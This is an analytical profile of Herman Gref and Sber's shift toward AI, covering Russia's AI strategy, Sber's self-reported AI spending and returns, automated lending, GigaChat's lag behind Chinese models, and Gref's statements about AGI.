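# Herman Gref, Sber's turn to AI and his public statements on AGI and AI risk

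## How Gref turned a state bank into a technology company

Herman Gref (also spelled German Gref) has run Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, since November 2007. He is its chief executive and chairman of its executive board, and in 2023 he won another four-year term. From May 2000 to September 2007 he was Vladimir Putin's minister of economic development and trade, known as one of the liberal reformers in Putin's early governments. The two have known each other since the 1990s, when both worked for the city of St Petersburg. Under Gref, Sberbank has become Sber, a group that offers food delivery, film streaming, cloud storage and a chatbot as well as mortgages, and that now builds its plans around AI.

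The Russian government controls the company with a stake of 50% plus one share (Ostroukh and Marrow, 2020, *Russia's largest lender Sberbank expects AI profit expansion*), and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, chairs the supervisory board. Few technology companies start with a business as large as Sberbank's. On a slide, the bank put its 2016 market shares at 40% of Russian loans to individuals, 32% of loans to companies and 47% of household deposits. In its annual report for 2023, it put its share of mortgages at 55.9%.

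### From savings bank to Sber

*Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) says that Russians associated the Sberbank of 2007 with rigid Soviet bureaucracy, and that many of them credit Gref's spending on technology with making it more efficient. In 2011 the bank set up SberTech, a software developer whose only client was the bank. SberTech later grew to 11,500 employees. In 2012 Sberbank also bought the investment bank Troika Dialog for $1 billion and Volksbank International of Vienna for €505 million, but both purchases went badly. By 2016 Gref was dismissing Troika as a "historical business", and Western sanctions over Ukraine undermined the European purchase, according to *This Russian Doomsayer Doesn’t Believe in Banks, But He Runs One* (2017), a Bloomberg story in The Moscow Times.

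Sberbank's interest in AI became visible around 2016. In April of that year the bank created a venture fund for start-ups in financial technology, big data and AI. In September Gref told an audience at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that the bank would use AI for 80% of its decisions within about five years (The Moscow Times, 2016). The bank then opened a laboratory for risk theory and data analysis with Moscow State University and started iPavlov, a neural network project, with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. iPavlov aimed to produce software by 2020 that could hold a meaningful dialogue with a customer. EWDN's *Sberbank inks R&D partnership on data analysis and artificial intelligence*, an undated report that seems to come from 2017, describes both partnerships.

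In December 2017 Gref made the case for the change in two speeches. On the 14th he told investors in London, "I don't believe in banks." Negative interest rates in Europe had reduced lending margins there, and he wanted more income from fees and technology before the same happened in Russia. On the 16th, opening a data centre at Skolkovo, the innovation district outside Moscow, he named Google and Amazon as competitors and predicted that both would move openly into finance during 2018. He said the bank's strategy would be "not to defend, but to attack" (TASS, *Sberbank’s CEO names Google, Amazon bank’s competitors*, 2017).

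This was an exaggerated description of the Russian market. Local companies dominated it, and regulation helped keep the American giants out, as Cordell (2020) pointed out in *Russia’s Sberbank Unveils Sweeping Transformation Into Tech Company*. Sberbank's main rival was Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, which was also the bank's partner in e-commerce and payments and had Gref on its board. Gref bid for a controlling stake in 2018, but Yandex turned him down, according to FinTech Futures' *Sber talks Big Tech strategy two years on from Yandex rebuff*. The bank then announced a $2 billion investment in Yandex's lines of business, and the partners agreed to separate in June 2020.

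Three months later, on 24 September 2020, Gref presented the new name in a 90-minute online show modelled on Apple's product launches. It featured a smart screen, a TV box, a payment system and a family of voice assistants. Sberbank put the cost of the new brand at about 2.5 billion roubles ($32 million) over five to six years. Gref had raised the idea in 2018, when he said the law required the financial part of the group to keep the word "bank" but everything else could be called Sber. The bank itself is therefore still called Sberbank. Both dates come from Interfax's *Sberbank presents new brand Sber* (2020).

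Investors reacted coolly, and the shares slipped 0.8% after the presentation. Euromoney's *Sberbank*, a profile of the bank's technology ambitions, questioned why it needed to lead in e-commerce and suggested that the strategy also appealed because the market might value a technology company more highly than a Russian bank. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, told Ostroukh and Marrow that November that banking would remain the main source of profit for at least three to five years.

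### Sanctions, GigaChat and two strategies

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Sberbank lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, and left the European market. Its net profit for the year fell by nearly 80%. The United States, Britain and the European Union also imposed sanctions on Gref himself. The bank's isolation made home-grown technology, until then a commercial bet, almost a necessity.

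On 24 April 2023 Sberbank announced GigaChat, a rival to ChatGPT. Both chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text and can therefore produce it. At first only invited testers could use GigaChat, through a closed channel on the messaging service Telegram. Gref called it "a breakthrough for the larger universe of Russian technology" in a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). Sberbank promoted GigaChat mainly as better at Russian than foreign systems, a claim that Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat* (2023) attributed to the bank without testing it. Developers have since used similar models to build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction.

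That December Gref made AI central to the bank's strategy for 2024 to 2026. He promised "a smart assistant for all areas of activity" and said he wanted AI to move most operational decisions online. Sanctions gave him a new argument for a course he had already chosen. Fabrichnaya and Marrow (2023), covering the event for Reuters in *Russia's Sberbank to invest over $4.8 billion in IT*, observed that he had been promoting the bank's technology long before the war.

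He presented the next strategy, for 2027 to 2029, on 12 November 2026, the bank's 185th anniversary. The Nizhny Novgorod news site V gorode N printed the company's announcement as *В день своего 185-летия Сбер представил новую Стратегию 2029* (2026). In it, Sber said it would use generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, to earn money as well as cut costs. It planned more personal financial products and AI systems for corporate partners. Gref spoke of creating new sources of income "explosively" but would not say how much the bank planned to invest in AI.

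He also announced that Sber will give up businesses that do not become profitable in the medium term and will keep subsidising only those it considers strategic. The reason is that the group's non-core activities lose money. In the first nine months of 2026 they brought in 419.3 billion roubles and cost almost 536 billion, according to Kommersant's *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026), and the figures for the year before were similar. Six years after the renaming, the very profitable bank was still subsidising much of the rest of the group.

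Gref led the turn away from pure banking, made the offer for Yandex, and presented the new name and the strategies, while his deputies run the work. Sberbank's (2017) programme for its December 2017 investor day listed Gref to speak on vision and Vedyakhin on data analysis and risk management. By 2020 Vedyakhin was supervising the bank's AI Laboratory along with its retail, corporate and investment businesses. Andrey Belevtsev heads the Technology Block, according to *Sber Presents 2026 Development Strategy*, a company release in Business Standard, and he spoke as chief technology officer at the 2023 strategy launch. Gref trained as a lawyer, and he talks about where AI is going as the executive who decides where Sber invests, while others build the models.

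### Drafting Russia's AI strategy

Sberbank also wrote much of the policy it would operate under. On 27 February 2019 Putin ordered a national AI strategy, due by 15 June, Bendett (2019) reported in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*. In May he told Sberbank to combine the competing ideas. He received the bank's draft that summer and approved the final text on 10 October in the *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), which required the government to set aside money for the strategy in every budget from 2020 to 2030.

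Sberbank led the drafting, and Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru and the oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed. The draft, which Bendett summarised in *Sneak Preview* (2019), covered research centres, tax incentives, shared stores of scientific data and rules on liability for harm caused by AI systems. The bank wanted at least half of Russian schools to use AI to tailor teaching to each child. It also wanted AI specialists to earn as much as their peers in the ten leading countries, so that they would stay. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences complained that the bank had defined artificial intelligence incorrectly.

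Petrella and colleagues trace two further documents to the bank: a "roadmap" for AI technology, which the government approved in October 2019, and the AI Federal Project of August 2020, which set targets and budgets for the strategy. Sberbank first estimated that the roadmap needed 392 billion roubles, but by February 2020 the figure was 244 billion. Sberbank offered to provide 112 billion of that, including almost 55 billion for AI in its own business. Planned federal funding for the AI Federal Project through 2024 fell from 90.5 billion roubles to 29.4 billion during the pandemic. Petrella and colleagues conclude that Gref could present himself as a good corporate citizen while making investments the bank would probably have made anyway.

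On their account, the Kremlin chose a bank because it saw Sberbank as proof that technology could fix an old Soviet institution, and because it distrusted Yandex, with which it had had open conflicts. No subsidiary of Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, had entered the competition to draft the AI roadmap. They suggest, more tentatively, that some officials may also have wanted to keep AI money from the army and the security services.

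Gaaze (2019) took a darker view in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece written during protests in Moscow. It discussed a plan for Sberbank and the city to run AI experiments on residents' anonymised data, with Gref on the supervising council alongside the mayor and senior Kremlin officials. RUSSOFT's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) listed the same council members, taken from the draft project. Gaaze expected Gref to become the country's "AI national commercial director" and the Kremlin to gain a tool for steering voters, but offered no evidence that anyone had built such a tool.

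In November 2019 Gref announced the AI Alliance, which joined Sberbank with Yandex, Mail.ru, Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor. The economy ministry was to oversee it. In remarks published by Invest in Regions, Gref said members would pool knowledge and technology and help carry out the national strategy. bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) reported that in the same week the bank unveiled Christofari, then Russia's most powerful supercomputer, which it had developed with the American chipmaker Nvidia. A year later, Petrella and colleagues found little visible cooperation among the members. The members' one success was in lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", zones where companies may test new technology under relaxed laws.

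### AI Journey and the other stages

Gref announced the alliance at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow, which Putin regularly attends. The 2021 conference, with 52,000 people registered, was Putin's third, according to the venue, WTC Moscow (2021). In 2026 he brought President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, and the two spent an hour and a half at Sber's exhibition and watched humanoid robots perform a ballet, according to Kolesnikov (2026) in *Сбер и молот*.

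The Kremlin's transcript of the 2024 session, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), shows what the conference is like. Putin toured the stands with Gref, gave a speech and thanked Sberbank. Gref thanked Putin for his "years-long support". Gref then moderated the discussion, in a format where nobody is there to challenge the host. He introduced each topic and called on each speaker, beginning with a guest from Dubai who praised Moscow's AI services.

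In this speech, Putin urged Russia to join the race for strong AI. Strong AI is the usual Russian term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work. Putin used it for something more capable, technologies that "will surpass humans in key activities".

Gref's other regular platforms are similar. Each June Sber hosts a business breakfast at the state-backed St Petersburg International Economic Forum (SPIEF). Russia has also used the forum to market "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds and controls itself, to developing countries, as Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. In October 2026 Gref promised a technological leap for 2027 at a conference of Sber's corporate university. Karpenko's *Греф анонсировал технологический прорыв Сбербанка в 2027 году* (2026),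 published on the website of Russian state television, relayed the promise with no outside comment. TASS, the state news agency, had done the same in 2018 with his forecast that AI's contribution to the world economy would grow sixteenfold by 2030, which it credited only to unnamed consulting companies.

Gref rarely faces hostile questions, and his statements about AI mostly show what he wanted a friendly audience to hear. There are some exceptions. Management takes questions from the audience at investor days, which Reuters and Kommersant have covered with some detachment, and in 2017 Gref could still give Bloomberg Television an interview in which he admitted that sanctions were making Europe very difficult for the bank. On stage at AI Journey in November 2025, the awkward question came from Putin, who asked whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellites. Gref answered that AI left little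 room for anything else, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025).

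## What Sber's own figures show about its use of AI

In the same exchange with Putin, Gref called AI "an extremely expensive toy", The Moscow Times reported. He has also said for years that AI more than pays for itself. These remarks are based on Sber's annual spending on AI and on the "AI effect", Sber's own estimate of what it gains from AI through higher revenue, lower costs and smaller loan losses. Gref usually gives both in round figures, at conferences or to reporters in the corridor.

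### Spending and returns

In July 2023 Gref said at a meeting with Putin that Sber invested about $1 billion a year in AI and got about $3 billion back. Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback* reported that Sber had earned 250 billion roubles from AI in 2022 and that Vedyakhin expected 350 billion for 2023.

In November 2025, Gref said that Sber had invested just over 100 billion roubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and would invest 350 billion in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). TASS's *Sber plans to earn $5.7 bln with AI use in 2025* (2025) and Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) give figures for the AI effect in the same years.

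| Year | Spending (bn roubles) | AI effect (bn roubles) | Part of the effect from generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | just over 100 | 440 | 10 |
| 2025 | 150 | 450 (forecast) | 50 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 350 (plan) | 550 (forecast) | no figure |

Gref's 2023 remark implies a return of 3 to 1, about twice the 2026 ratio of 550 billion roubles to 350 billion, or about 1.6 to 1. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because in 2023 he spoke of AI technologies in general for both spending and return. For 2026, he said that the sums he listed would go "practically all" on generative AI, while the payoff would come from AI as a whole. The 550 billion therefore includes gains from credit-scoring and pricing models that Sber built years ago, but the 350 billion leaves out most of what those models cost.

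The ratio was above 4 to 1 in 2024 and 3 to 1 in 2025, and it drops in 2026 because spending more than doubles in one year. Taras Skvortsov, Sber's chief financial officer, argued in December 2025 that the bank had to invest upfront "to reap the benefits later". If he is right, some of the return on the 2026 spending will come in later years.

It is fairer to compare spending on generative AI with the returns from generative AI alone. In 2024 Sber spent about 100 billion roubles and got 10 billion back, or ten kopecks per rouble. For 2025 it expected 50 billion on spending of 150 billion, or 33 kopecks per rouble, which is a big improvement but still a heavy loss. Some of that 50 billion may not be new money, because the forecast return from all other kinds of AI fell from 430 billion to 400 billion. Generative models may have taken over work that older models did. Gref seems to want this,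 since he told TASS that all of Sber's revenues should gradually come from generative AI.

Gref's date for generative AI to break even has slipped. In December 2024 he forecast that it would be close to breaking even by 2025 and that Sber would start making money from it in 2026 or 2027. In November 2025 he said it was not paying off. At Sber's investor day on 12 November 2026, he said generative AI did not yet pay "for us or for anyone in the world" among the companies that build it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). He added that AI spending as a whole was "absolutely" recoverable and that starting so early had saved the bank.

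He also warned investors that the balance would get worse between 2027 and 2029 because costs would grow faster than returns. Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026) quoted him as saying that Sber would go ahead anyway because it could not carry out its strategy without the investment. He cited the president of Google, who had said that investing too little would cost far more than investing. Two weeks later Gref said that the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis. Vedomosti's *Греф: ИИ-пузырь плавно сдувается и не несет рисков финансового кризиса* (2026) gave the explanation that spending had outpaced adoption, which also describes Sber's own generative AI rather well.

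### How solid the totals are

In March 2024 Sber expected about 800 billion roubles of profit from AI over 2024 to 2026, Cyprus Mail reported. By November 2025 the figure was 1.4 trillion. Interfax's first report said this covered 2024 and 2025, but its *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025), published the same evening, said 2024 to 2026. The second period must be right, because the yearly figures add up to 1.44 trillion over three years and only 890 billion over two.

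It is less clear why the forecast rose so much. An effect of 800 billion over three years averages about 270 billion a year, less than the 350 billion Sber already expected for 2023, so the two forecasts probably measure different things. Subtracting the 600 billion of planned spending from 1.4 trillion gives 800 billion, which suggests the earlier figure was net of costs, but the match could be a coincidence.

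The closest figure to an actual result for 2026 is Gref's statement at the investor day that Sber had earned "about 1.5 trillion" from AI in the last three years. If he meant 2024 to 2026, Sber has roughly met its forecast, though seven weeks of 2026 remained, so the total must be partly an estimate. In August 2024 Kirill Menshov, then Sber's head of technology, gave the same figure of 1.5 trillion for the effect of AI over the five years from 2020 to 2024, in an interview with Ferenets, *Данные порождают данные* (2024).

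Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026) still gave planned spending for 2026 as 350 billion on the day of the investor event. The old strategy had a public target of 600 billion over three years, as Kommersant pointed out, but from 2027 there is no such total to check spending against.

Even a reliable total would be an estimate, because an AI effect is the difference between what Sber earned and what it would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe. Someone has to decide how much of a loan's income to credit to the model that chose the offer, and how much to the bank's brand, branches or cheap deposits. Two teams may also claim the same gain. In November 2025 Sber and ten other financial companies signed a common method meant to address these problems. It includes formulas, worked cases and rules against double counting,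 according to AI Alliance's *The first industry methodology for assessing the financial impact of AI implementation* (2025). Companies enter their own data into its calculators, and Vedyakhin chairs the alliance's supervisory board. Dmitry Grigorov of Alfa-Bank, which also signed, said the method still needed sections on model risk.

Other banks report far smaller gains. According to the same Interfax story about the central bank's survey, VTB had saved 15 billion roubles through AI so far, and T-Bank expected "tens of billions" for 2025. Sber is bigger and started early, but much of the gap may come from what the banks count. Sber includes extra revenue, better pricing and smaller credit losses, whereas VTB's figure is for savings.

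Gref's claims about growth look weak even on Sber's own figures. When the bank announced a record net profit of 1.7 trillion roubles for 2025, he called AI "a key driver of our growth" in a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026). Profit had risen by about 120 billion roubles from the year before, while the AI effect had risen by 10 billion if 2025 went to plan. AI may well account for a large part of Sber's total profit, but on these figures it explains little of that year's increase.

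### Automated lending

Sber has used AI longest in lending, and Gref has given his most specific numbers about lending. He has changed what he counts over time, so the figures do not form a single series.

In November 2023 Gref said that Sber issued about 60% of all loans without human intervention and wanted to reach 85%, then 100%. The 60% did not yet include products such as project finance. He also said that no other bank in the world could lend to companies entirely on an AI decision, according to Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*. In March 2024 he said that AI was making all decisions on consumer credit, mortgages and car loans, and 40% of decisions on corporate loans. The targets for corporate loans were 60% by the end of 2024 and 80% by the end of 2026.

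In the latest figures, from February 2026, AI made 99.9% of all decisions for individuals and an average of 75% for companies, "with the exception of two products", which Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026) did not name. A decision on a company took five to seven minutes. If the 75% measures the same thing as the earlier 40%, Sber was close to its 80% target ten months before the deadline. The two excluded products make that uncertain, because Gref mentioned no exclusions when he set the target.

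These are also shares of decisions, and a share of the money lent could look quite different. Sber has more than three million corporate clients, and most of them must be small. If a bank automates thousands of small loans and leaves a few very large ones to a committee, it can report 75% while people still decide where most of the money goes. In the central bank's survey of AI in finance, Russia's systemically important banks said that AI was close to fully autonomous in scoring individuals and small firms, but that human involvement remained mandatory for complex loans and large requests. Sber is one of twelve such banks, and eleven of the twelve use traditional AI in credit scoring and risk management. Other large Russian banks now describe much the same practice as Sber, whatever lead Gref had in 2023.

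Gref's boldest claim in February was that the "cost of risk", meaning losses on loans, was 60% lower than in manual processes. To show that AI caused the difference, Sber would have to compare similar loans, which is hard because it divides applications between AI and staff. Suppose AI handles the routine applications and loses 1% of the money lent, while staff handle the difficult ones and lose 2.5%. Losses in the automated group are then 60% lower, even if the software judges no better than a person would. Comparing with earlier years is also difficult because interest rates, the state of the economy and the data available on borrowers have all changed. Losses also fall when a bank rejects more applicants.

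For a convincing test, Sber would send a random sample of comparable applications to experienced loan officers, keep the approval rate the same for the officers and the AI, and follow both groups of loans until borrowers repaid or defaulted. Interfax's report does not say what Sber compared. For loans to individuals, Sber has few human decisions to use in a comparison, since people make only one in a thousand.

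At the same event Gref said, "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes." On 4 December 2026, however, he told a Sber conference called "Made in Sber" that people would set goals, make decisions and answer for the results. "Technology will take all the routine, but not choice," he said, as quoted in Kommersant's *Греф назвал ИИ главным инструментом для повышения производительности труда* (2026). He said that the year had been difficult, the economy was cooling and the old model of growth had run out of resources, and that the only way out was higher productivity, with AI as the main tool. AI already decides almost every personal loan at Sber, which is hard to reconcile with his statement about choice unless he now counts those decisions as routine.

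Sber has published few measurements to support Gref's case that AI raises productivity. Menshov told Ferenets that GigaCode, Sber's assistant for programmers, speeds up development by 25%, but he didn't explain how Sber measured this. Vedyakhin has forecast that AI could raise productivity by 11% to 22% in some sectors of the Russian economy.

### GigaChat, chips and the gap with China

Most of Sber's AI money now goes into generative models, where Gref openly acknowledges a lag. At Sber's SPIEF breakfast in June 2026, he put the gap with China at about six to eight months and called it "not critical". In a clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI development gap*, he blamed the gap mainly on a shortage of computing power. He also said China was about half a year behind the United States, which would leave Russia a year or slightly more behind the United States.

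By September Gref was more pessimistic. "We are still behind, and I am afraid this lag will persist," he said at GigaConf, Sber's technology conference, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. He now put the gap at about six months. Developers improve a model by training many variants and keeping what works, and Gref said the winners are those who can run many such experiments in parallel. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. BFM.ru reported that speakers at an information security conference later that month, including Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, expected the chip shortage to widen the gap.

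Vedyakhin was blunter, telling Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in June 2026 that the model Sber offers to foreign governments would start out slower than Anthropic's models, Grok or DeepSeek, and "not as smart". This is consistent with Gref's estimate, since a model six months behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is weaker than DeepSeek's current one, but neither remark indicates the size of the gap.

A six-month lag means that GigaChat can do today what a Chinese model could do half a year ago. An outsider could check this by running GigaChat and a series of older Chinese models on the same tests and finding which release GigaChat matches. The tests would have to separate Russian from other languages, because Sber has always promoted GigaChat on its Russian, and a model can write excellent Russian and still be poor at mathematics or code. Gref cited "our estimates" for the gap in June and "all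 estimates" in September, and named no test either time. Until an independent comparison supports it, his six-month figure is the opinion of a well-informed executive who has reasons both to call the gap manageable and to stress that he needs more chips.

Sanctions block Russia's access to advanced Western hardware. In March 2024 Gref said that Sber had become less reliant on vendors and was gradually replacing everything the bank used with its own equipment. This evidently did not include the chips that run large models, since Gref discussed buying Chinese-made chips to power GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026. Sber's new strategy includes investing in its own data centres, and Gref has not ruled out buying companies in that market.

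Chinese chips would solve only part of the problem. Vedyakhin pointed out that existing language models work with CUDA, the American company Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Companies that buy another make of chip have to adapt their programs to a different system. He expected any alternative to struggle to set a new standard.

He also doubts that building ever larger models is the best approach. He says the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, has reached "a saturation point", and that users need solutions to specific problems at a reasonable cost. A credit-scoring model, for example, does not need literary knowledge. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, made a similar argument at GigaConf, saying that how people use a model matters more than its size. They have a point about banking, since most of Sber's AI effect comes from systems that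 are not chatbots. But a company that cannot get enough chips would naturally prefer compact models, and these do little for Gref's aim of keeping up with China.

Sber wants to sell its sovereign AI to countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania that worry about privacy and the content of Western models but cannot afford to build their own. Vedyakhin promises that the model "will align with your values", and Sber sees demand for models trained on local material. A government might reasonably accept a weaker model in return for control over it, but it is unclear how much control it would get from a Russian state bank that is itself trying to buy chips in China. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported "significant demand" on Vedyakhin's word and named no country that had bought a model.

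## What Gref has said about strong AI and AGI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories have AGI as their stated goal and hope to reach it with the same kind of large generative models that Sber is building. Gref is not known to have committed himself or Sber to AGI, although he may have done so in a speech between 2019 and 2023. He has made forecasts about AGI, mostly in autumn 2026, some of which are hard to reconcile with one another.

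### Who wants AGI

Putin has stated the goal most plainly. In 2024 he urged Russia to join the "global race" for strong AI and called this a "direct duty", according to the President of Russia transcript. He appealed to what he called worldview sovereignty, arguing that the people who build AI systems put their own values, language and history into them, so Russia has to build its own if it wants to determine its future. He gave no date for strong AI, but said "a growing number of experts" believed it would emerge in the foreseeable future. TASS's headline, *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon*, changed this to "soon".

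Gref spoke next and did not take up the subject. He listed five areas that Russians had raised most often in their questions to the president, including roads, slow enforcement of court decisions and overworked teachers. He then asked the guests how AI could help.

Sber has helped plan research that touches on AGI. It worked with HSE University in Moscow on a foresight study meant to inform the government's unified research programme for AI. In November 2025 the AI Alliance published *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта*, a report on what AI will look like in ten years. "Elements of AGI" is the eighth of its ten research directions and gets eight pages, about as many as each of the others. A similar list from HSE University puts reasoning, reflection and lifelong learning under that heading, all of which researchers can study without committing to build AGI.

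Sber's own laboratories work on more everyday problems. A presentation by the company's main centre of AI expertise, the Practical Artificial Intelligence Center, lists recommendation systems, AI in medicine, teams of agents and language models for structured data. When Ferenets asked Menshov in 2024 what Sber expected in the age of AGI, Menshov began with better customer service and voice assistants that are harder to tell from a person.

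The term AGI has been used loosely around Sber's events since at least 2020. *Humans Keep It One Hundred*, by Shavrina, Emelyanov and colleagues, describes an AI Journey competition to build a system that could pass the final school exam in Russian. The paper counts victories at chess and Go as achievements of AGI, although a program that plays one board game is narrow AI.

Vedyakhin has come close to contradicting Putin. In July 2026 he told the Chinese outlet GeekPark that models cannot yet set their own goals, so the task is "not a race for AGI" but "practical, hands-on" AI. He wants "controlled autonomy", in which agents must perform well on routine work before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure. AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) reports the interview and says the alliance's stand at that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference included a "self-developing" agent.

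His point about goals is weak. A laboratory that wanted AGI would work on the missing ability next, and a system could match people at most mental work even if people still chose its goals. His point about the harm mistakes can do is stronger. An agent that wrongly approves a loan does much more harm than one that books the wrong ticket. He was speaking specifically about factories and healthcare, so he may not have meant to rule out all AGI research. Sber's shortage of chips may also partly explain his position.

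The two positions are compatible because Putin gave Sber no deadline for strong AI and defined it by performance in "key activities". A collection of very good practical systems might one day meet that definition. This evidence suggests that AGI is the state's ambition. Sber helps plan some of the research and otherwise builds products.

### Forecasts from 2024 to September 2026

In March 2024 Gref told a young audience in Sirius, on the Black Sea coast, that people had expected creativity, and the ability to make something new out of existing information, to always remain human. He said the past year had proved them wrong and that "we have all greatly underestimated this technology". He predicted that generative AI would be an ordinary part of life within three years, and that the next stage would be AI that splits a large task into smaller ones and organises the work itself, according to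 World Youth Festival's *We grossly underestimated artificial intelligence* (2024).

Both predictions have held up, although the second was less bold than it may sound, because developers were already experimenting with such agents in 2023. According to Kommersant, Gref told a Sber audience in December 2026 that agents "analyse, compare, plan" and would very soon be as normal as mobile banking.

His forecasts in 2026 were less consistent. In February he said that, looking five years ahead, he could see no banking function that AI could not perform autonomously, according to Interfax. But in September he told an audience that AI would not replace chief executives within ten years, РИА Новости reported. In June he spoke of systems that carry out complex intellectual tasks on their own, Vorobyeva (2026) reported for the technology site Ferra. In September, however, he said it was too early to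 trust agents with complex tasks, even though they had become more accurate over the year, according to ПРАЙМ.

The June and September remarks are compatible if he meant that agents can do such work but not reliably. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. That success rate is high enough for an impressive demonstration but too low for closing a company's accounts.

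Between those two remarks, on 4 September, he gave an interview to Vesti, the news service of Russian state television. Ananyeva (2026) reported that he expected "explosive growth and change of everything" people were used to within three or four years, and that he said no other technology had affected the economy so dramatically. But his estimates of AI's effect were much more modest, at up to 1% of GDP before 2030 and about half a percent of GDP a year after that. If he meant half a percentage point of extra growth each year from 2030, the economy would be about 5% larger by 2040 than it would be without AI's contribution over that decade.

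Five per cent is a lot of money, but it's a small effect for machines that could do most mental work as well as people. Either Gref did not expect AGI in that sense before 2040, or he expected companies to adopt it extremely slowly.

### AGI in name, and no "monster"

Gref made his most direct forecast about AGI at GigaConf later that month. V gorode N reported, citing TASS, that he expected someone to declare the next AI models AGI but said no "monster" would replace the human mind.

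Gref was predicting what the next models would be called. He did not say who would declare them to be AGI, what they would have to be able to do, or whether he would agree. A developer could fulfil the forecast just by announcing that its model was AGI. Gref seemed to regard the name as a side issue, because he went on to say that the next problem would be less about AGI and "how to correctly name" the next achievement than about how to combine a person and AI effectively.

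Gref was thinking of "immersive" AI, which a person could use "natively" in complex thinking, with all its abilities available. He called this joining of people and AI a colossal breakthrough and expected it between the 2030s and the 2040s, definitely not around the end of the 2020s. He gave no year for AGI and spoke only of "the next models", which could mean months.

He did not explain how the joining would work. It would have to go further than the agents Sber sells, which take over a task and return a result. In a December 2026 talk reported by ПРАЙМ, he said of agents, "You set the goal, and then the agent works." With the AI he described at GigaConf, the person would keep thinking and the machine would take part in that thinking, which might require anything from a better interface to a device connected to the brain.

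Gref's two claims about AGI are in tension, because a system with AGI, as usually defined, could replace a human mind in most jobs that need one. To hold both, he has to believe either that the next models will not really be AGI, or that people will keep some of the thinking for themselves however capable the machines become. His other remarks suggest the second. In November, according to ПРАЙМ, he said that nobody could yet trust AI to rethink the basis of a business model, and he regularly reserves goals and final decisions for people. The word "yet" leaves open how long he expects this to last.

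### The "child" and the limits of language models

On 23 October 2026, at the annual conference of Sber's corporate university, Gref said that AI was still "a baby", however frightening or advanced it might seem. РИА Новости's *Греф сравнил современный ИИ с ребенком* (2026) quotes his reasoning. Almost all of today's AI is based on LLMs, he said, which learn from human language and are therefore a product of what people know, from ancient times to the latest articles on the internet. In his view, LLMs work faster than people, miss nothing and notice every pattern, but they learn only from the data people have given them through language. They also reproduce only the intellect, he said, while feelings and emotional intelligence are "not about artificial intelligence".

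Kondratyeva (2026), covering the speech for Vesti, reported that Gref concluded current models have limited potential. He does not say so outright in the longer quotations, although that is the natural way to read them.

The remark about emotions matters less for AGI than it may seem, because the usual definition concerns mental work, and a system could do such work without feeling anything. The remark also seems at odds with his 2024 lecture, in which he said that generative AI "understands all the emotional nuances of language". The Practical Artificial Intelligence Center lists "emotional artificial intelligence" among its subjects. Gref may be making a reasonable distinction between recognising a feeling in a text and having one.

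His main claim, that models are limited because they learn from accumulated human knowledge, is incomplete, because what a mind learns from does not by itself limit what it can work out. Mathematicians also learn from accumulated human knowledge, and some of them go on to prove things that nobody knew. Gref made much the same point in 2024, when he said that AI had turned out to be able to create new things.

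Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, and strong evidence was already public when he spoke. On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the standard method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had long built other results on the assumption that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The new method brings it down to 1.9992. The difference is too small to notice on a real computer, but the model disproved the assumption even though it had presumably learned from many papers that took it for granted.

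A day later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

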